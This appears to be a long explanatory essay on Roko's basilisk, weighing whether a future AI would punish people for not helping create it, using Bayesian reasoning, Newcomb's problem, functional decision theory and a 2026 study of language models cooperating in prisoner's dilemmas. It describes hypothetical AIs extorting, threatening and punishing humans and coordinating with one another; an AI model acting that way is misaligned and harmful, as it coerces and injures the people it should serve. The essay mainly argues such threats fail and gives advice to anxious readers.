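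But an AI that reasoned like this would care whether people complied with its threat, not just whether they had heard of it, and most people who discuss the basilisk reject it. The objection that a different AI might punish the helpers is also well known, because it usually comes up in the same discussions. If fame makes a threat worth carrying out, it does so for both AIs, though perhaps not equally.

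The focal point is also less clear here than in the Grand Central case, because people who have heard of the basilisk don't agree on which AI it is, and its two popular versions call for different actions. So an AI that looked back at these people couldn't treat the story as a clear instruction that they had understood and ignored.

### AIs come from human training

Companies build AIs to do something useful, and almost all possible minds would do nothing useful, so nobody will pick an AI at random from among them. Even the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI that destroys the world by pursuing a trivial goal, would have been built to make things that people buy. So we can't say that two opposite AIs are equally likely just because both are possible, and the version of the mirror reply that rests on the enormous variety of possible minds fails.

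Horosphere also concludes that the AIs people on Earth might build will probably have similar values, because they are a tiny part of all possible AIs. If some of them lean towards punishing refusers, the others probably will too, so we can't expect an equal number to lean the other way.

This is a good reason to think one scenario is likelier than its opposite, but not to think it is that particular one. Interstice made a different rough guess, that AIs with human-like values would be the largest single group, even if most AIs didn't have such values. If developers partly succeed in giving AIs human values, many AIs will have something like them. If developers fail, the AIs could end up with almost any values, and no particular set will be common. Interstice added that AIs descended from today's language models might see people as something like their ancestors. An AI of this kind would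 be equally unlikely to punish people for building it or for failing to build it.

Training on human writing doesn't obviously favour either scenario. People have written a great deal both about gods and rulers who punish the disloyal and about how unjust this is. They have also written about Roko's basilisk, usually to criticise it. Researchers could look for direct evidence by giving existing AIs various goals and seeing whether they more often choose to punish people who refused to help or people who helped. A consistent result would be relevant to the second row of the table, but it would be weak evidence about a much more powerful system that someone else might build years later.

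### Whether a threatener's words are evidence

Pascal's mugger has an advantage over any rival that Pascal might imagine because the mugger has told him what he will do. In the comments under the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, Tom McCabe asked why refusing to pay should make the threatened deaths more likely rather than less. One commenter replied "Because he said so" and added that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

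One commenter objected that the mugger doesn't claim to be an ordinary person. If he really has powers from outside our world, what we know about people may not apply to him. If he doesn't, he has told an outrageous lie for profit and we shouldn't trust him. The reply was that he would still be a thinking being of some kind, and that the link between words and deeds would be weaker across such a wide class but not absent. Another commenter pointed out that people have an obvious incentive to lie when making threats. A further reply was that the mugger has no equally obvious reason to want to harm people only if he does get the money.

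Suppose that a mugger who will harm people unless Pascal pays is ten times as likely to say "pay me or else" as a mugger who will harm them only if Pascal pays. By Bayes' theorem, hearing those words multiplies the odds of the first kind of mugger over the second by ten. If both kinds are equally likely to say this, the odds stay the same.

The difference in likelihood needn't be large. A commenter on *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Sanjay, noted that some philosophers regard testimony as a basic source of evidence, so that someone's saying a thing is in itself some reason to believe it. Even a person who thinks these philosophers are almost certainly wrong shouldn't be completely sure of it, and so should trust a claim someone has actually made slightly more than an invented one. If the promise is large enough, that slight difference can decide a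 standard expected utility calculation.

People can weaken this evidence by responding to it. If somebody always pays when a stranger makes a big enough claim, strangers will learn to make such claims whether or not they are true, and the claims will no longer help distinguish honest threateners from the rest. One commenter under the 2007 post imagined a mugger who had made smaller threats before and had kept his word each time, whether or not he got the money. He would be more convincing because his record would be evidence about him in particular, not just about people in general.

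The punishing AI has said nothing, and it has no record of keeping its word. The people who imagined it would probably have written the same posts whether the eventual AI was going to punish refusers, helpers or nobody. So by the test from Bayes' theorem, their posts don't make either scenario likelier than the other.

A commenter on the 2007 post suggested that people can mug themselves by wondering whether some ordinary act will decide the fate of an enormous number of beings. Another disagreed, because such a person has no evidence in either direction, whereas a real mugger's threat is slight evidence that must be given some weight. A third wondered whether even a stray thought might be evidence, since whoever ran the simulation could have planted it. Perhaps it is, but the same operator could also have planted the thought of the opposite scenario. A person who fears a punishing AI is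 in the same position as the person with no mugger, without evidence that favors either scenario.

### Cases in which the two sides should not cancel

If we could cancel every threat by imagining its opposite, we would ignore dangers we should take seriously. In *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*, Sanjay proposed the "Reversal/Inconsistency Test", under which we should treat a case as a Pascal's mugging and ignore it when the reasoning for an act seems to support an incompatible act equally well. He contrasted the original mugger with an imagined "anti-mugger" who would give Pascal an even larger reward for refusing, and saw no reason to favour the one who happened to be talking.

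A commenter replied with the example of an armed robber who demands a wallet. The robber might be planning to shoot only people who hand over their wallets, but everything we know about robbery makes this much less likely than a plan to shoot those who refuse. Another commenter answered that the test doesn't apply here because the opposite story isn't comparably plausible. Both seem right. We can see the gun, we know what guns do, and we understand why a robber would want the wallet. The four factors for the threat are therefore all fairly high, while the probability of the reversed motive is close to zero.

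Voting shows that even a low probability can give us a reason to act. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Pascal’s Mugging*, gives voting as an everyday case that doesn't plausibly count as a mugging, although a single vote very rarely changes a result. Suppose an election has a one in a million chance of turning on one vote, and the better candidate would bring each of five million people a benefit of one unit. The expected benefit of voting for that candidate is then five units. Under the counting rules of an ordinary majority vote, a vote for a candidate can't make that candidate lose, so imagining that it will doesn't cancel the expected benefit. We may be wrong about which candidate is better, and we have to judge that by evidence about the candidates.

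AI safety research is a harder case. Sanjay considered a person who thinks there is only a one in a trillion chance of human-level AI in the next 200 years, but that 10²⁰ lives depend on it. Sanjay argued that safety research fails the test for such a person because it might accidentally speed up AI development, set a young field on the wrong course, or build the mistaken ethics of its own time into the machines. Sanjay objected that nobody so far from the danger could tell which actions would help, not that the chance was too small.

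The commenter who had raised the robbery answered that people who try to achieve something are generally more likely to bring it about than to prevent it. This is a sensible presumption about research, where people can check partial results and abandon what doesn't work, but it is easy to abuse. Another commenter replied by inventing "Trass, the Tin-and-Brass God of Mugging" and claiming to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by refusing to give Trass a wallet. If trying were enough, we would have to accept that claim. Trying helps only when people can find out what affects the result, which safety researchers can do to a degree and someone trying to please Trass cannot.

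The closest of Sanjay's examples to the punishing AI is set in an imaginary country, where a woman called Cassie makes 100 specific and varied predictions that all come true. She then predicts that the country will probably be destroyed. Its people can save it only if they all stamp the correct foot, but nobody knows whether that is the left or the right, and stamping the wrong one will destroy the country at once. Cassie's record is excellent evidence that the country is in danger, but it doesn't help anyone work out which foot to stamp. Similarly, evidence that superintelligence is coming can be very strong without indicating whether to help or refuse.

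Sanjay concluded that the people should ignore a politician who campaigns for stamping the left foot, but a commenter noticed a mistake. If doing nothing leaves a 70 to 90 per cent chance of destruction and stamping either foot reduces it to 50 per cent, everyone should join the campaign, even though there is no more reason to stamp the left foot than the right. Two opposite acts can be equally good and both be better than doing nothing. Whether this is true with punishing AIs depends on how each one treats people who do nothing, as it did with the AI that punished everyone who failed to hinder the basilisk.

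Sanjay also claimed that if the mugger was slightly more likely than the anti-mugger, the anti-mugger could offer more. A commenter objected that this reasoning would work against any decision. Someone who wants to give money to an animal charity could imagine a demon who will make everyone on Earth suffer if they donate. However unlikely the demon is, they can imagine a harm large enough to outweigh the good the charity does. The mirror reply therefore can't rely on raising the imaginary penalty at will, since a defender of the threat can do the same.

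In the robbery and the election, we know how the act leads to the outcome, and we have seen many similar acts before. We know some of this about safety research too, but are less certain of it. For a punishing AI, we know part of the first step, because money and work affect which AIs people build. We know of no process that leads from a person's refusal to their punishment by a machine that didn't exist at the time. There are also no past cases of an AI punishing people for building it or for failing to build it. If there were, the comparison would be more like the robbery, and it would be wrong to treat the two scenarios as canceling out just because we can imagine both.

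### Why the famous scenario feels likelier

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. It often works, because common things are usually easier to remember than rare ones, but publicity can also make things easy to remember. Roko's basilisk has a name, a history and many articles about it, while most of the opposite scenarios have none of these.

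Added detail has a similar effect. In the early 1980s, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the combination can't happen without the break in relations. An invasion made the break easier to imagine. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) includes both effects among the errors people make about disasters.

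A detailed account of why and how an AI would punish people, and which records it would consult, can be more persuasive than the bare claim that some AI might punish people. But each detail, like another row in the table, is one more thing that has to be true, so it can only lower the scenario's probability or leave it unchanged. People can also underestimate unnamed scenarios by comparing the famous one with a single alternative at a time. Suppose the famous scenario has a probability of 1 in 500,000, and a hundred separate unnamed scenarios that reverse its advice each have a probability of 1 in 20 million. The famous scenario is 40 times as likely as any one of them, but the hundred together are two and a half times as likely as the famous one.

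Horosphere worried about having encountered the basilisk before any of its rivals. The order in which people encounter ideas depends on what they read and who recommended it. Another person could have read Roth's story first and spent weeks worrying instead about having helped.

Fear can make a scenario even easier to bring to mind. Raemon, the LessWrong moderator who wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, says that when frightened new users posted about such extortion, others would explain why they needn't worry, and the new users would come back with a special case that the explanation hadn't covered. In Raemon's experience, no explanation was ever quite enough, because the person could always wonder whether they had misunderstood it. Raemon thinks that for many of them, worrying about the threat mainly produced more worry.

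The post suggests that people who have been distressed for more than a week consider why they are still thinking about the threat. The question might be important, or they might find it interesting. They might have got stuck on something frightening and confusing. Or they might already have been anxious about something else, and the threat gave them something to focus on. Raemon thinks the last two are more likely for somebody in distress, but admits that it is hard for that person to tell.

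None of this refutes the argument, since an anxious person can be right. Raemon recognised that the post might seem to diagnose people who wanted an answer, and asked readers whether it had. But the strength of a person's fear isn't a reason to think one scenario likelier than its opposite, because the fear would be just as strong if no punishing AI were ever going to exist.

More analysis doesn't always help. One reader commented that they had been thinking about the subject for about ten months and recognised the loop in themselves. An essay that Raemon recommended as a calmer way to think about distant intelligences had made the idea a little scarier for them.

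Raemon's practical advice is mostly ordinary, such as getting sleep and exercise (a ten-minute walk is enough to start), spending time with friends and finding something else interesting to think about. A worried person can also ask a friend to take the question seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. Raemon recommends seeing a professional if the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, and guesses that depression or anxiety needing treatment plays a part in more than 30 per cent of cases that last over a month. Raemon offers these suggestions as first guesses and had not personally seen anyone who was very worried stop worrying. A commenter who agreed about therapy added that the therapist doesn't have to understand acausal trade to help with the anxiety.

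## Whether an AI would have any reason to carry out the punishment

The last of the four steps was follow-through, or carrying out the punishment. The figure of one in a thousand was invented, and there is a good argument that it is far too high. Punishing someone for not having helped uses resources and can't make the AI's creation happen any earlier.

Causal decision theory therefore gives the AI no reason to carry out the punishment. If the AI wanted to influence people alive at the time by punishing someone, it would do better to punish those who disobey its current orders, since nobody can still help to create an AI that already exists.

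### Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma

Logical decision theories reopen the question of whether an AI would have any reason to carry out the punishment. They are usually explained with Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before leaving, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind.

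A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. If the chance that the opaque box is full is *p*, taking it alone is worth *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. Functional decision theory, the logical theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats the choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has modelled. If the output is "one box", the opaque box is probably full, and the expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If the output is "both", the expected winnings are 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box. So does evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it.

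Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or both. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent preferred taking both and 31 per cent preferred taking one. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats the problem as a real test of the rival theories and rejects the common view that it could never arise.

A punishing AI is like the agent in Newcomb's problem, and the people in its past are like the predictor. Their help corresponds to the million dollars, and what the AI would save by not punishing corresponds to the $1,000. If the AI accepts the help and then punishes nobody, it has taken both boxes. If it punishes the people who refused to help, it gives up the $1,000 on the theory that people helped because they could predict it would punish refusers.

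But the AI already knows that it exists and who helped, which is like seeing what is in the box before choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of the problem in which both boxes are transparent. Once the agent sees the million, she takes the extra $1,000 if she follows either causal or evidential decision theory. If she follows functional decision theory, she still leaves it, because an agent who would take it would probably have found the box empty. So an AI that followed evidential decision theory would have no more reason to punish than one that followed causal decision theory. To have a reason, the AI would need to follow a theory on which it chooses a general policy and keeps to it whatever it has since learned. It would have to keep to that policy even though it punishes only people who refused to help, and so knows that the threat failed on each of them.

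The prisoner's dilemma raises the same issue, and the players don't have to be exact copies, as they were in the earlier example. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the players 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. They think it prudent to cooperate with someone who will make the same choice 90 per cent of the time. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 points on average and defecting 1.2. With these payoffs, the advantage disappears once the chance of matching choices falls to 75 per cent, so a weak resemblance between the players isn't enough.

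An AI that began with causal decision theory might replace it, but probably not in a way that would lead to punishment. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI is about to be copied and will then play against its copy. It has a causal reason to rewrite itself as a cooperator before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change, but not afterwards, when the change can no longer affect the copy. Such an AI would come to keep commitments only in dealings that begin after it changes itself, and a person's decision about whether to help create the AI always comes earlier. A LessWrong user made much the same objection to Horosphere, who accepted it for causal effects but thought an AI could have non-causal reasons to adopt a logical theory. However, an AI could have such reasons only if it already gave weight to non-causal reasons.

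### The condition for follow-through

Even an AI with a logical decision theory has to compare the cost of punishing with what it gains. Let *V* be the value to the AI of a person's compliance and *C* the expected cost of a policy of punishing that person for refusing. Let *d* be the rise in the probability of past compliance that depends on the AI's really punishing refusers. Follow-through is worthwhile only if

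*dV* > *C*

If *V* is 10⁶ and *C* is 10, *d* must be greater than 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000. In Newcomb's problem, *V* is $1,000,000 and *C* is $1,000, so *d* must be greater than 0.001. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time gives a *d* of 0.98, nearly a thousand times the minimum. Even 50.1 per cent accuracy would be enough. For a punishing AI, the question is whether people today can predict its behaviour at all.

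*d* reflects only the help that depends on whether the AI would actually punish, so it can be zero even when people are frightened into helping. Suppose 1,000 people read about the basilisk and 20 of them start to help. If the same 20 would have helped an AI that was never going to punish anyone, *d* is zero. The table keeps *V* at 10⁶ and *C* at 10.

| People who comply if the AI will punish | People who comply if it won't | *d* | Gain from punishing, before costs | Worthwhile? |
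|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2% | 1.9999% | 0.000001 | 1 | No |
| 2% | 1.99% | 0.0001 | 100 | Yes |
| 1% | 2% | −0.01 | −10,000 | No |

In the bottom row, a real danger of punishment makes people less willing to help, perhaps because they would rather stop anyone from building such an AI. That was Mijic's reaction to the argument.

Even if existence is worth far more than 10⁶ units to the AI, as a defender of the threat might say, one person's help hardly ever decides whether an AI comes to exist. If existence is worth 10¹⁵ units and one person's help raises the AI's chance of existing by one in a billion, that help is worth 10⁶ units.

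Horosphere suggests that the AI could lose less by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible worlds. If it punished one refuser in 1,000, its expected loss would fall from 10 units to 0.01, and *d* would only have to exceed 10⁻⁸. But people would then have to respond to the difference between an AI that punishes one refuser in 1,000 and one that punishes none, which is even harder to predict than whether an AI would always or never punish.

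### Why bluffing is cheaper

The best-known explanation of why *d* should be close to zero is Yudkowsky's 2014 statement, reproduced in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. He begins by arguing that the AI would have no causal incentive to carry out the punishment, but he doesn't treat this as decisive. Causal decision theory has many academic critics, and he had proposed a rival theory himself. He says that most challenges to the view that rational players must defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also challenge this first reason for dismissing the basilisk.

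Under Yudkowsky's own theory, even players who both want to cooperate need certain knowledge about each other. He believed that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to become a target for this kind of blackmail even by trying. If an AI could influence people this way, he argued, it would much prefer that they believe the threat without its having to carry it out, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by gaining the other player's trust and then defecting. Two AIs that knew each other very well and badly wanted to cooperate might be able to rule out such cheating. Yudkowsky asked why a person would make that effort, even if they could, only to give a blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threats.

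Yudkowsky wrote this reluctantly, because describing the obstacle might help someone find a way around it, and he kept some further obstacles to himself for the same reason. He concluded that, as far as he knew, Roko's basilisk does not work and had never caught anyone. Horosphere wondered whether the undisclosed obstacles exist or Yudkowsky only wanted to reassure people. Nobody else can assess them, so the case has to rest on the ones he gave.

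A reply to Horosphere's question on LessWrong said that a person would have to model the AI accurately enough to tell one that will really punish them from one that only seems likely to when they imagine it. According to the reply, this would take mathematics or an analysis of a particular design, and it would have to cover the AI's own estimate of how well the person understands it. General philosophical reflection would fall far short, and the AI would know that. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* offers the guess that a person would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting it.

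People don't have to be good at telling real threats from bluffs for punishing to be worthwhile, though. Suppose they help only if they judge the threat to be real. If their judgement is right exactly half the time, *d* is zero. If it is right more than 50.0005 per cent of the time, *d* exceeds 10⁻⁵ and punishing is worthwhile. If only one person in 10,000 would act on such a judgement, it has to be right more than 55 per cent of the time. So to show that punishing isn't worthwhile, one would have to show that people are almost exactly as likely to help a bluffing AI as a sincere one, not just that they are bad at predicting superintelligent AIs.

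There is a good case that an AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment, since people's worries about the basilisk, and the posts that prompted them, would be the same whether or not it punished anyone. The LessWrong reply cites an earlier argument in which someone asked whether a superintelligence could really push the chance of its having to punish them below 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, answered, "Flatly: yes." That answer is too confident, since people can learn a little about future AIs from the way companies build present ones. But no known evidence distinguishes an AI that would carry out this punishment from one that would bluff.

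Horosphere answers in the April 2026 post that most of the AI's mind is irrelevant, because the argument for punishing people is short, a human can follow it, and it contains everything on which the AI's decision depends. If the person and the AI both reason through it, they will reach the same conclusion. An analogy from Yudkowsky and Soares seems to help here. Two calculators of different designs both show 7,336 when they add 6,288 and 1,048, and we can know this without studying their circuits. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes at length, also thinks that distant agents could reach agreements through short proofs about each other, without detailed simulations.

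The person and the AI are working through the same argument. An AI deciding whether to punish someone also has to consider what resources punishment would take, what else it could do with them, and whether the person would have behaved the same way if it had been bluffing. It can follow the shared argument to the end and then take that last point into account. Horosphere replies that, under a logical decision theory, if the AI can discard the argument, the person was mistaken to find it sound. That is true, but it doesn't help defend the threat, because the person may well have been mistaken. A short proof would also have to be about how the AI actually makes decisions, and nobody yet has that decision procedure.

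Horosphere also accepts that either answer might be self-fulfilling. If people and AIs both expect punishment, that could give AIs a reason to punish, and if neither expects it, there may be no such reason. The shared argument doesn't show which answer is right. Horosphere leans towards expecting punishment because the idea has disturbed so many people, but a bluff would have disturbed them just as much.

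A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worried about what would happen after people developed AI, when that argument would no longer apply. Advanced AIs might, for example, know enough about one another to overcome Yudkowsky's obstacle. That would endanger the AIs, and perhaps whoever depended on them, but it wouldn't give people today the knowledge they lack.

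### Why a known refuser is a poor target

Logical decision theories also apply to the victim. In Soares and Fallenstein's "counterfactual blackmail", a researcher has a virus that will cost a wealthy AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The virus would cost the researcher as much, so the researcher releases it only when confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus. If the AI had been certain to refuse, the researcher would not have released it.

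Yudkowsky and Soares use an example with smaller sums to show that whether a victim should pay depends on how often the blackmailer threatens people who would refuse. Their blackmailer threatens to publish a secret, which would cost both parties $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She is a perfect predictor and makes the threat only if she expects payment, so a victim who would refuse is never threatened and loses nothing, while one who would pay loses $1,000. If she mistakenly threatened a refuser 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing would have an expected loss of $900 and would still be better than paying. Above 0.1 per cent, paying is better. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a case for paying, which looks like a slip for 0.11.) If she threatened everyone, regardless of whether they would pay, a refuser would lose the full $1,000,000.

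The victim's refusal therefore deters only a threatener who predicts accurately, would rather not carry out the threat, and decides whom to threaten by predicting who will give in. A punishing AI might predict people very well, since it comes later and can study the records. If it decided separately about each person, it would gain nothing from a policy of punishing someone who was always going to refuse, and *d* is zero for that person.

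The AI might instead have a single policy for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people consider the threat, and a policy of punishing refusers would make 100 of them help. If the AI had no way to make exceptions, it could then have a reason to punish the other 900. But an AI that could tell who would have given in has no need to punish anyone, because those people have already helped and the threat had no effect on the rest. The AI has a reason to punish a committed refuser only if it can't tell such people apart from those who would have given in, or if people in the past could foresee that it would make no exceptions. Either condition makes the scenario less likely.

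Some frightened readers think they are safe only if they committed to refusing before they heard the argument. Soares and Fallenstein consider a similar case, "retro blackmail", in which a researcher has the AI's original program before the AI has made any commitment. They argue that the AI should commit anyway, because a researcher who understood the program would foresee the commitment. Functional decision theory makes commitment unnecessary, because an agent who follows it already acts as she would have committed to act. If this theory is correct, it isn't too late for these readers to refuse.

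### Criticism of functional decision theory

Many philosophers think functional decision theory is incorrect. Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on the theory and recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper. He later published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he also explains why he thinks the theory is wrong. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is also largely negative.

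The critics accept that people can benefit from being the kind of person who refuses blackmail. But they deny that this makes it rational to refuse once the letter has arrived, when the choice is between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. They argue that a demon who harmed all rational people would put them at a disadvantage, but that this wouldn't show they were making a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the demon's test is unfair because the demon responds to how people think, whereas the blackmailer responds only to what they will do. They admit that they have no formal definition of a fair problem.

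One defence of the theory is that a person holding the letter can't be sure they are the real victim. They might be part of the blackmailer's prediction, in which case refusing prevents the letter from ever being sent. Critics find it implausible that anyone should accept a certain loss on this basis. Schwarz calls such advice "insane", according to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post describes the debate as having reached an impasse, and proposes that the two sides have different aims and that the theory makes more sense as an account of commitment.

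Logical theories are also technically unfinished. To apply one, an agent has to work out what would be different if a fixed procedure had produced a different output. Soares and Fallenstein report that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of this, and Yudkowsky and Soares list discovering such logical connections among their main open problems.

Neither side of this dispute favours the basilisk. If it is irrational to refuse to pay once the letter has arrived, it is also irrational for an AI to spend resources on punishing someone who has already refused. If the logical theories are right, the AI might have a reason to follow through, but people have a reason to refuse. The threat could work if the AI followed a logical theory and the victim gave in whenever yielding looked better at the time. That is possible, since an AI and a human may reason differently. The AI would still have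 to find that its real intention to punish, and not just its reputation, had made the victim more likely to help.

### Mirrors, promises and spite

The AIs in the mirror scenarios have to meet the same condition. An AI that would rather not exist might punish the people who built it so that fewer people would have helped. For this AI, *V* is the value of someone not having helped, and *d* is how much the punishment raises the probability that they didn't. People in the past can't distinguish its real threats from bluffs either. By the time it can punish anyone, it also knows that its threat has failed.

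If the obstacle is the same for both AIs, it lowers *p* and *q* by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same but the difference between them shrinks. With the earlier figures, in which the threat was twice as likely as its mirror and each penalty was a billion units, helping reduced the expected punishment by 25 units. If the probability of follow-through is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the reduction is 0.000025 units, which would justify almost no sacrifice.

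One possible exception is an AI that punishes people for yielding to threats. It might do so in front of other AIs, to discourage them from making threats later. This would be an ordinary causal reason to punish, which the basilisk doesn't have.

An AI would usually need fewer resources to get help with a promise than with a threat. If a share *r* of *N* people comply, an AI that carries out its threats has to punish (1 − *r*)*N* people, while one that keeps its promises has to reward *rN*. Suppose a million people know about the AI and one in 1,000 helps. The threat then requires 999,000 punishments and the promise only 1,000 rewards. Even if each reward took 100 times the resources of a punishment, the rewards would take only about a tenth as much in total. At that ratio, the threat takes fewer resources once just under 1 per cent of people comply.

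Threats take the fewest resources when nearly everyone gives in, because a threat that always works never has to be carried out. Few people have set out to help a punishing AI, so promising rewards would take fewer resources than threatening punishment, unless fear would persuade many more people than hope. The AI could break a promise as easily as it could bluff, so people would have as little reason to expect the reward as the punishment. But an AI that wants help and follows a logical decision theory would still have to consider promising rewards, and a person who refused such an offer would lose only the chance of a reward.

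An AI might punish people without hoping to influence anyone, either out of spite or because it believes they deserve it. Roth's bored AI, for example, takes revenge on its creators. For an AI like this, neither *d* nor the danger of bluffing matters, and it will punish people if it values doing so more than the resources it uses. A policy of refusing threats offers no protection either, because the AI doesn't choose its targets by predicting who will give in.

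But such an AI does not fit the argument for helping, in which the AI punishes people because doing so is useful. A defender of the threat then has to explain why the AI would resent people who did nothing rather than people who did something. People usually judge harmful acts to be worse than failures to help. An AI that had absorbed this view might be more inclined to blame people who recklessly built a dangerous system than strangers who stayed out of it. This is a guess about an imaginary motive, but it is at least as plausible as the opposite guess.

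### How language models handle such problems

Researchers can now test how existing AIs reason about such choices. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. They sampled each decision ten times. When they said nothing about similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

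Six of the models never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent similarity, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and stopped cooperating at higher levels. Models that cooperated usually explained it as the best choice for themselves. Some treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they differed on what that player would do otherwise. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, cooperating is better than defecting above 50 per cent similarity if a player who doesn't match always defects, and above 75 per cent if that player always does the opposite.

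These models can evidently act on a link between two decisions even when neither causes the other. But some did so on poor evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to similarity scores made of random noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players. A punishing AI would be dealing with a great many people, none of whom would have received a score for their similarity to it.

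Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. They credit Caspar Oesterheld and others with first establishing this trend. The trend does not show that punishment is more likely. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box in the standard Newcomb's problem, but it recommends taking both when the boxes are transparent and their contents are visible, and a punishing AI would likewise already know what people had done. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models had to choose without knowing the other player's decision. A more relevant experiment would be to tell a model that someone had already refused to help it, and then ask whether it would accept a loss to punish them.

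## What changes when there are many possible AIs

The rival AIs described earlier have a motive to punish the basilisk's helpers because they are competing with it. If people might build any of several AIs and only one will end up in control, helping one lowers the others' chances, so the others have a reason to discourage that help.

Interstice made this point to Horosphere on LessWrong. Horosphere accepted that many possible AIs would have an incentive to act against people who gave in to the basilisk, but they disagreed about how much this matters.

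### One AI among a hundred

Suppose that *n* AIs are equally likely and that at most one will exist. Each threatens to punish everyone who didn't help it. Let *A* be the total probability that one of them exists and carries out its threat, so that each contributes *A* ÷ *n*. A person who helps none of them faces a risk of *A*. Helping one AI protects the person only if that AI is the one that exists, so it removes only *A* ÷ *n* of the risk.

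Now add an AI that punishes anyone who yields to a threat and leaves refusers alone, and let its probability be *B*. If every punishment means a loss of *H* and helping means a loss of *c*, helping is the better choice only if

(*A* ÷ *n* − *B*)*H* > *c*

Let *A* be 10⁻⁶ and *n* be 100. Helping one AI then removes a risk of 10⁻⁸. If *B* is 2 × 10⁻⁸, helping adds twice as much risk as it removes. The helper's total risk is 1.01 in a million, compared with 1 in a million for someone who refuses, so refusing is better even if helping takes no effort. The table uses a penalty of a billion units and varies the number of AIs.

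| AIs demanding help | Expected loss removed by helping one | Expected loss added by the AI that punishes yielding | Net gain from helping, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | −19 |

If only one AI makes demands, a second AI that punishes yielding cancels the threat only if it is about as likely to exist as the first. If a hundred AIs make demands, the AI that punishes yielding needs only a hundredth of their combined probability. A person can't avoid this by dividing their help among the AIs. If half as much help earned half as much leniency, giving half the help to each of two AIs would remove the same 10 units as helping one in full.

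These figures assume that the hundred AIs are equally likely. If one of them had 5 per cent of the total probability, helping it would remove 50 units and add 20, so it would be worth helping if the burden of doing so were under 30 units. The advice changes once an AI's share exceeds 2 per cent, because helping it then removes more units than it adds. Horosphere's belief that the simplest basilisk is more likely than its competitors therefore matters a great deal, even if that basilisk is still improbable.

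The total also has to stay the same as the number of AIs rises. If each of the hundred AIs had its own one-in-a-million probability, helping one would still remove 1,000 units, however many others there were. So naming more AIs doesn't by itself weaken the first threat. Dividing by *n* is appropriate for someone who starts with a credence that some AI will punish them and then realises they don't know which.

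In another respect, the model favours helping, because it assumes that yielding to one AI leaves the other 99 threats unchanged. Interstice doubted this and compared yielding to paying the Danegeld, the money that English kings paid to Viking raiders, who came back for more. Giving in to the AIs most inclined to extortion gives other AIs a reason to make demands too. In the model, if yielding made the other threats just over 1 per cent more likely or more severe, refusing would be better even without a separate AI that punishes yielding.

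A rival AI still has to meet the condition for following through on its threat. Competition gives it a motive comparable to the basilisk's but no better way to make its threat credible.

### One dominant AI, or many that act as one

Horosphere first replied that there might not be any rival AIs. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, is about whether the future will be shaped by a single superintelligence or by several that cooperate or fight. Horosphere thought the basilisk would probably be harmless if many AIs agreed on norms protecting humans, but that a single dominant AI was a real possibility and would still be a threat.

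Interstice answered that the argument requires only that more than one outcome be possible. The model above assumes that at most one AI will exist. Helping has less benefit because a person choosing now doesn't know which one it will be.

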